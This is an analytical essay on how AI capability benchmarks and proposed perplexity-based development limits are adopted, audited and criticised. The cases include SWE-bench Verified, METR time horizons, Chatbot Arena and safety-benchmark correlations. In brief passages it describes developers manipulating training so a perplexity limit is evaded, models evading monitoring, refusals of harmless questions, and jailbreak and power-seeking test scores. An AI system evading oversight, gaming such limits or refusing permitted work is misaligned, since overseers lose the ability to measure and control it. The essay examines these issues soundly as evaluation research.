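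Eriksson and colleagues based this account on other people's studies and did not count how often the pattern occurs. In the four recent cases below, the test and the model often came from different organisations, and one measure spread mainly through a graph.

### SWE-bench and its checked subset

SWE-bench, which academic researchers released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each problem is an issue that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a fix. Software then runs two sets of tests that weren't shown to the model. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while the other checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

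In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench intended to be more reliable. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company used software tasks to judge how well its models could act on their own, as part of its policy on dangerous capabilities. But some of the original tests rejected correct fixes, and some descriptions were too vague to show what the tests required. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three people checking each one, and kept 500.

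OpenAI's rivals quickly adopted SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic reported a score of 49% when it released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, and Google reported a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash that December. The test ran automatically, was hard enough to distinguish between models, and covered work that customers pay for.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and leaked answers as the reasons.

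To look for faulty tests, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description. In another 26, the tests covered things that weren't in the description, such as two other bugs that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

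The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and the 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set. But a model that solved all the other problems and none of these would score 83.6%, and the record was already 80.9%, so very little of the remaining gap to 100% could have measured programming ability.

The leaked answers were a separate issue. The projects behind SWE-bench are public, so their code and later fixes can end up in a model's training data. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models about each problem over 15 rounds. All three, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID number.

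GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned an option that wasn't required by the description but had been introduced in a later version of the software. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, and the record had risen by six points in the previous six months. Leaked answers could explain a gain of that size, but OpenAI did not show that they explained this one.

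OpenAI had a possible motive for dropping SWE-bench Verified, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record, but it was criticising its own benchmark and published examples that other people can check. The research group Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, though it still lists results on 484 of the problems. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro until better tests were ready. It had found some leaked answers there too, but fewer, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

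The sponsor of SWE-bench Verified stopped trusting the test after 18 months. Three experts had checked each problem before its release but missed many of the flaws. Some of these became obvious only once models were good enough to fail for reasons other than lack of skill.

### METR's time horizon

SWE-bench scores can't go above 100%, and it's hard to know what an extra five points would mean for someone's job. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure that avoids both problems, called the *time horizon*. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

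*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation in three steps. Researchers first record how long human experts take over various tasks, from a few seconds to several hours or more. They then run a model on the same tasks and estimate how its chance of success falls as the human time gets longer. Finally, they find the length at which the chance is 50%. METR uses a logistic curve for the second step. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's time horizon, the curve is

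chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

The constant β sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. The researchers choose the h and β that make the model's actual successes and failures as likely as possible. Suppose they get an h of one hour and a β of 0.7:

| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| **15 minutes** | 80% |
| **30 minutes** | 67% |
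| **1 hour** | 50% |
| **2 hours** | 33% |
| **4 hours** | 20% |
| **8 hours** | 11% |

This model would still fail a third of half-hour tasks, and someone who needed it to succeed 80% of the time could give it only 15-minute tasks. It would also complete some tasks that take a person all day. The hour is how long a task takes a person, and the model might finish it in two minutes.

METR originally found that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months, a result people could grasp from a single graph. *Against the METR graph*, a critique in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posted the graph on X, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Transformer also regularly cited the graph.

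Forecasters took up the measure within weeks. The AI Futures Project used it in the timelines behind its April 2025 scenario "AI 2027", and later called it the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. OpenAI included METR's estimate for GPT-5, a little over two hours, in the safety report it published with the model in August 2025. That December, the UK government's AI Security Institute applied the idea to its own cybersecurity tests and found that the length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months.

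Forecasts based on the time horizon have mostly been too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence, a METR researcher found that software predictions made in mid-January for 2026 were much too conservative within weeks. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing spending.

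### Criticisms of the time horizon, and METR's replies

Some of the criticism concerns how people read the graph. Thomas Kwa of METR responded in January 2026 with a post called *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*. Readers who want a stricter standard than 50% can use an 80% version of the chart, on which a model's horizon is much shorter, as in the table above.

A more serious problem was that METR ran out of long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. If a model's true horizon is 16 hours and β is still 0.7, the curve predicts that the model will pass 94% of one-hour tasks and 67% of eight-hour ones. When the test contains almost nothing longer, researchers have to infer the 50% point from a small number of failures on easier tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky results could move it by hours. METR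 responded with Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. Even so, Lee (2026) warned in April, in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

METR released another set of longer tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, so the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* expected had not yet arrived. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and at the original rate of doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026.

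Critics also asked whether success on software tasks is a good guide to performance on other work. METR's November report included tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on some of these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results, since reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a program can check the answer. METR did find that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the time horizon may indicate whether models are getting better at this work, but not how good they are at it.

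The other dispute is about the scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before. It noted that METR's time horizon also sped up in 2024, though by less. *General capability and capabilities generally* points out that the intervals on the Epoch index depend on modelling assumptions, so equal increases in score need not be equal gains in capability, just as a rise in IQ from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in intelligence as one from 85 to 100. It also doubts that METR's result is independent confirmation, because models and benchmarks influence each other and the two measures could share a flaw. If developers concentrated on coding and mathematics in 2024, for instance, any index weighted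 towards those subjects would speed up.

The time horizon has a natural unit, hours of human work, so a four-hour horizon represents twice as much work as a two-hour one. But a model with a four-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable, and the step from two hours to four wasn't necessarily as difficult as the step from one to two.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues published in October 2025, tests whether AI agents can do paid work by giving them real freelance projects. Human judges decide whether a client would find an agent's work at least as good as what a professional delivered. The best agent at the time met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

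When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for the new model and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic hadn't made the benchmark, so it couldn't design the projects to suit its model. But it did choose to publish the comparison, in which its new model scored nearly twice as high as OpenAI's. A company can pick favourable tests from the many that outsiders have written, so the scores it publishes are less impressive than the same scores would be on tests that somebody else picked.

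SWE-bench Verified became a standard because several rival developers reported it in release after release. One prominent release isn't enough to make the Remote Labor Index a standard, and it may spread more slowly because people have to judge the finished work, whereas software can score a SWE-bench answer in minutes. Human judging also protects the index from some of the problems that led OpenAI to stop trusting SWE-bench Verified, since a judge can accept a good solution that the test's makers hadn't thought of.

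### Perplexity as a shared limit

AI companies normally publish scores to show how capable their models are. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure to help developers agree on when to hold back. On 22 November Pachocki suggested that companies set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they had become better, by some agreed standard, at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

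A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers take a passage that the model hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The *log-perplexity*, which is the same quantity as the pretraining loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

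If a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3, or 0.77. Perplexity is e^0.77, about 2.2, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

Pachocki published results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February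 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from inside a company that the first stage of training was still improving. But OpenAI measured them on text from its own codebase, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. The post calls this unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that the test data is small.

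Log-perplexity can also mislead when comparing models that divide text into tokens differently. In the example above, the model gave the whole passage a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.1. A second model could give the passage the same probability but split it into two tokens instead of three. Its log-perplexity would be 1.15 instead of 0.77, although it predicted the text equally well. Developers can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for every company.

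### Anthropic's reply

The proposal got a quick response. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for limits, and *Don't Worry About the Vase* urged Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain why it objected. On 4 December, Kaplan published the figures and explained the objection. Anthropic's curve also falls over time, but the two companies used different data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

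Kaplan's main objection is that log-perplexity misses what models learn from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. He compared OpenAI's own figures with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the numbers:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.90 | 127 |
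| **o1** | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | about 0.90 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss gives a rough minimum for its capability but no maximum. The size of these gaps depends on which benchmarks the index includes, and an index weighted towards mathematics and code would favour o3. But the choice of benchmarks probably doesn't fully explain the order, and the same pattern appears in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. *Don't Worry About the Vase* made a similar observation about OpenAI's curve, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together despite being released almost three years apart.

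Pachocki had already acknowledged this gap. Larsen and colleagues list it as one of four difficulties he named. The others are comparing companies, connecting perplexity to tests people can act on, and not knowing how low perplexity can go. He proposed using perplexity together with other measurements, so the two chief scientists disagree less about the facts than about how much weight to give perplexity.

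The second objection is that companies could get around the limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan thinks a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero makes its perplexity infinite, yet the model could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones, and might not be able to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

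Perplexity can also mislead without any cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that it doesn't always give the better score to the more accurate model. Suppose two models each answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives every correct answer a probability of 0.6, so it gets all ten right, with a log-perplexity of 0.51. The second gives nine correct answers a probability of 0.99 and the tenth 0.2. It gets one wrong but looks much better, with a log-perplexity of 0.17, because it is more confident.

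Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on the first stage of training would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic trains models in thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also pointed out that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train, so capabilities could jump once a limit ended or if a company broke it.

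Larsen and colleagues share most of these worries but would still support the limit if a reasonable third party enforced it. They argue that an imperfect standard would slow development now and that companies could amend it later. Their argument is strongest if the alternative is no limit at all, and weaker if agreeing on a perplexity limit would use up the political will for something better. They acknowledge that risk but consider it smaller than the benefit.

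Kaplan would also track capability after all training is complete, whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He wants independent auditors inside the companies to check the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a partly different list: AI's share of AI research, human oversight of AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. These measures may all be closer to what people fear than perplexity is, but they are harder to define and to compare across companies.

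### Who adopted the measures, and how fast

| | Proposed by | First prominent use by others | What ended or threatens its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified** | OpenAI, from an academic test | Anthropic's release, two months later | Faulty tests and leaked answers |
| **Time horizon** | METR | Forecasts, within weeks | Too few long tasks, and weak coverage of work that needs judgement |
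| **Remote Labor Index** | Mazeika and colleagues | Anthropic's release, within 13 months | Slow and costly judging |
| **Perplexity as a limit** | OpenAI | Anthropic's figures, 12 days later | Missing half of training, and easy to manipulate |

Rivals responded fastest when responding took the least work. AI companies already had their loss figures, and anyone could run SWE-bench Verified with free software. METR's measure required hundreds of hours of timed human work, but forecasters could adopt it just by citing METR's results. Adoption did not depend on strong evidence that the measures were valid. SWE-bench Verified was checked unusually thoroughly for a benchmark, yet its most damaging flaws became known only after companies had reported scores on it for more than a year.

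OpenAI could stop reporting SWE-bench Verified and advise others to do the same, but it could not withdraw the test or correct the scores that companies had already published. METR has replaced its tasks twice while keeping the same measure, because a time horizon is expressed in hours of human work rather than as a share of one fixed set of problems. This has kept the graph in use after earlier tasks became too easy for models, but the drawback is that it combines results from different tests.

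## Audits of widely used capability benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified showed that a widely used benchmark isn't necessarily sound. Researchers have checked other popular benchmarks by collecting new questions, tracing how companies produce their published scores, and asking models the same thing several times. Of these checks, the one on ImageNet gave the most reassuring result.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

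By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet pictures for almost ten years. The classifiers might have been learning the quirks of those pictures rather than getting better at recognising objects. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set to find out.

The team collected photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr, ImageNet's original source, at around the same time as the original pictures. Online workers viewed the photographs in grids of 48 and selected those that showed a given object, with at least ten workers judging each picture. The team also put some original ImageNet pictures in the grids to measure how often workers selected them. It then chose ten new pictures for each of the 1,000 categories so that their selection rates matched those of the originals.

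Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most models, but their order hardly changed:

| Model | Old pictures | New pictures | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PNASNet** | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| **NASNet** | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| **ResNet-152** | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| **VGG-19** | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| **AlexNet** | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

With 10,000 new pictures, chance could account for only about one point of the fall. A simple formula describes the results well:

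new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 70% on the old pictures should score about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scores 80% should score about 68.6%, so a 10-point gain on the old pictures becomes a gain of about 11 points on the new ones. The latest models lost slightly less accuracy than the others. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old pictures, the latest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning.

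Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were a little harder. When they chose the pictures that workers had selected most often, models scored about two points higher than on the original test. The choice of pictures alone could therefore move the average score by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst of the networks that came after AlexNet. The experiment can't rule out that reusing the test had inflated every model's score by the same amount, but that would not have affected the ranking.

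### Rankings that outlast scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt draws a more general argument from results like these in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers put their test data on the internet and used it thousands of times, although statisticians advise keeping such data locked away. He argues that benchmarks worked because they mainly produce rankings of models, which carry over to new data much better than scores do.

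Models keep their ranking on a harder test if they all lose about the same amount of accuracy. Recht and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why years of reusing the original test did so little damage. Researchers may have used the test in a restricted way, so that they learned little about the particular pictures in it. Or, because researchers trained the networks in much the same way on the same data, the networks may have been too similar for any of them to fit the test unusually well. The experiment's results don't support one explanation over the other.

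Hardt does not think that rankings of language models are as reliable as those from the ImageNet contest, where everyone had the same training pictures. Developers of language models choose their own data and often keep it secret, so one may have included far more exam-style questions than another. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating, because a model can practise a type of question without having seen the answers to the test. But it still distorts comparisons, just as a weaker student who crammed for an exam can beat a stronger one who didn't.

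Hardt's remedy is to train all the models on the same practice questions for a benchmark before testing them on it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52 for the models as released, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs on average. After this training, the average τ rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs.

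The method was tested on models with at most 14 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot apply it to a company's private models because they cannot retrain them. It also measures a model's potential, while most customers use a model without retraining it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a variant that needs only one example from the benchmark instead of a training set and also made the rankings on two mathematics tests more similar.

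Hardt also worries that language model developers now combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose a leaderboard orders two models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A comes first on two tasks and model B on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 against 1.67. Then add two weak models that finish last on the first two tasks but land between B and A on the third. A's average rank worsens to 2.00 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

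### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began in 2023 as an academic project, has no fixed set of questions that could leak. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Software turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 20 points should win about 53% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that some companies had tested several versions of a model privately and could choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

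Publishing only the best result raises the score even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose each version deserves 1,200 points, but because the number of votes is limited, its measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. That is about what the margins of error in the experiment described below imply. The best score then averages 1,200 plus 10 times the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution:

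| Versions tested | Expected maximum | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 1,200 |
| **2** | 0.56 | 1,206 |
| **10** | 1.54 | 1,215 |
| **27** | 2.00 | 1,220 |

Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, said in a published reply that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes the higher score is taking advantage of the noise.

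New votes gradually remove the bonus. If three-quarters of the winner's votes come after the company has chosen it, the 20 points shrink to about 5. Arena estimates that the bonus is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and then falls towards zero. Singh and colleagues give larger figures from a simulation, but the figures are inconsistent. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20, although testing more versions should produce a larger gain. Arena also objects that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions.

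The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues believe that only some companies knew they could test many versions. Arena replies that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can do so. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena points out that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models.

Private testing also gives companies more of the public's prompts, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena responds that this is weak evidence about its leaderboard, which is based on human votes, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge.

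If the versions really differ, the winner may be the one that best suits voters' tastes. Meta first entered a Llama 4 model customised to appeal to people. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025), and then added the publicly downloadable version. Arena's policy, last updated in April 2026, requires developers who want a score before release to confirm in writing that they will release the identical model.

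### What benchmark papers report about validity

Voters' preferences are a proxy for a model's usefulness, and most benchmarks rely on a proxy. Bean and colleagues examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks justify their proxies. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for relevant keywords, which left 2,189. A language model cut these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

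The experts found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from data that was easy to get. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and sometimes the only evidence was an argument that the design was realistic. In 32.4% of the papers, the results were compared with human performance.

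These figures are based on what researchers wrote, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never explained why. The experts' judgements were also difficult, and when two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review counts each benchmark once, however many people use it, so it is better evidence about how researchers make benchmarks than about the few that become standards.

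Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used models' results to test whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named for. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that a reasoning test and a knowledge test often ranked the models as similarly as two tests with the same label did. In a subset of the benchmarks, tests with the same scoring format agreed more than tests with the same subject. A high "reasoning" score may therefore reflect something broader than reasoning, or partly a skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

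### Getting easy questions right every time

Benchmarks usually report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can get easy questions right consistently. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

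Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated the chance that a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. Suppose a model always gets three of the questions right and answers the fourth correctly five times out of six. It has given 23 correct answers out of 24, or 96%. But the chance that four tries picked at random from those six were all correct is

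5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/3

so the family scores only 33%.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged 85.8% when a question counted only if all 16 tries were right. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 tries right 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because the mistakes cluster on certain questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

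Models with similar single-try scores can therefore differ greatly in reliability. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 points lower than GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points lower on consistency, although 4.4 of those points were due to refusals to answer harmless questions. All 18 models rank the same on both measures, except for two pairs of neighbours that swap places. The usual single-try score thus gives nearly the right ranking here, but little idea of how far apart the models are for someone who needs every answer to be correct.

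The 86% figure doesn't apply to easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, so a business that processes only text would probably see fewer errors. Individual human testers also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right, and nobody measured how they would do on 16 tries.

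### Can a benchmark stand for general ability?

Some benchmarks are meant to measure broad abilities. GLUE, a set of language tasks that preceded SuperGLUE, was presented as a test of general language understanding. Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that no benchmark can measure something so general. Their paper's title refers to a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world, and finds a door marked "everything else" that leads outside.

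Any benchmark has a limited set of tasks, which particular people chose at a particular time, often because the data was available. General ability isn't limited to a fixed set of tasks, so there is no complete list from which to draw a fair sample. Raji and colleagues conclude that a benchmark can measure how well a system does a specific task, but that researchers mislead themselves when they treat the score as a measure of progress towards general intelligence. They recommend benchmarks with a narrower, clearly stated purpose, along with other methods, such as studying a system's errors.

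One reply is that a test can predict results on tasks it doesn't contain. Zhang and colleagues found that, after models had equal practice, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores across 24 benchmarks, so one number for each model would predict most of its results fairly well. For the models as released, the factor explained 70%. It correlated closely with how much computing power developers had used to train each model.

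But most of the 24 benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, and a factor they share may not extend to running a business or caring for a patient. Models that do research-level mathematics can miscount coffee mugs. A score can be good evidence that one model will do better than another on similar tasks, but Raji and colleagues are right that it doesn't measure general ability. Freiesleben and Zezulka suggest stating exactly what someone wants to conclude from a score, listing the assumptions this requires, and narrowing the conclusion if the evidence for any assumption is weak.

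### Benchmarks that keep changing

Researchers could replace a fixed list of questions with a *dynamic benchmark*, in which people look for questions that the best current model gets wrong and add them to the data. Developers then train a new model on the larger dataset, and the process repeats. This should keep the test from becoming saturated and direct effort towards what models still do poorly.

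Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* that, in their model of the usual procedure for adding new questions in rounds, performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds. Later rounds can lose their effect, for example, because each new batch of the same size is a smaller share of the data, which leaves less pressure to learn from it. After ten such batches, a model that got every question in the newest one wrong and everything else right would still score 90%.

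As a model improves, errors in a benchmark's answer key account for a larger share of its apparent failures. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of yes-or-no questions and a model truly gets 95% right. The model will appear to fail 6.8% of the questions, and the key will be wrong for 28% of those. If the model improves to 99%, the key will be wrong for two-thirds of its apparent failures. Selecting questions that a good model fails therefore also selects for faulty questions. Kelly and colleagues had to deal with this problem. Of the 251 question families that people had found easy enough, a quality check removed 115 for faults such as ambiguous wording and wrong answers.

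The proof shows only that progress can stall. Shirali and colleagues also describe a more complicated procedure that guarantees more progress. But changing the questions makes it hard to compare scores from different years. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of tests for robots and other systems that act in physical or simulated environments, recommends keeping a fixed snapshot of each version and setting clear rules for retiring old tasks.

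### Three claims about a benchmark

Someone who says that a benchmark "works" could mean any of three things, and each needs a different kind of check:

| Claim | Who needs it to be true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **The score is right** | A regulator who sets a pass mark | Write new questions in the same way and test the same models |
| **The ranking is right** | A researcher who compares methods | See whether new questions and related tests give the same order |
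| **The ranking matters** | A customer, or a field that wants to know if it is advancing | Compare the ranking with results on the work people care about |

A regulator who required 75% accuracy on ImageNet would have passed ResNet-152 on the original test images and failed it on the new ones, but a researcher choosing between ResNet-152 and AlexNet would have made the same choice with either set. The audit of SAEBench showed that not every benchmark produces such reliable rankings.

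According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, roughly 20% of ImageNet pictures could reasonably have more than one label, although the answer key allows only one. When experts listed all the labels that fitted each picture, the differences between models shrank. Some of the progress on the leaderboard may therefore have come from models getting better at predicting which label the original annotators had chosen.

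## Safety tests as standards

AI developers also publish scores on safety benchmarks, which test for problems such as bias, dishonesty and willingness to help with crimes. A new model may score higher than the last one only because it is more capable, so a higher score does not prove that the company has made its models safer. For example, a model that knows more facts will repeat fewer common myths, so its truthfulness score can rise even if nobody worked on truthfulness.

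### Safety scores that track capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how often this happens. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and put them on the same scale. As each model's capability score, they used the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

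| Benchmark | What gets a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| **QuALITY** | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| **ETHICS** | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| **TruthfulQA** | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| **MT-Bench** | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| **CrowS-Pairs** | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
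| **Human-written jailbreaks** | Resisting prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards | −0.31 |
| **MACHIAVELLI** | Not seeking power or doing harm in text games | −0.50 |
| **Sycophancy** | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| **WMDP, biology** | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues compare safety tests against the average correlation between capability benchmarks, which was 0.68. The top four look like capability tests by that standard, but the comparison is slightly unfair because the capability score combines 12 tests. This makes it less noisy than any single test, so most tests correlate better with it than with one another. A typical capability benchmark would correlate with the capability score at about 0.84, the square root of 0.71. By this stricter standard, QuALITY still looks like a capability test, and ETHICS and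 TruthfulQA come close.

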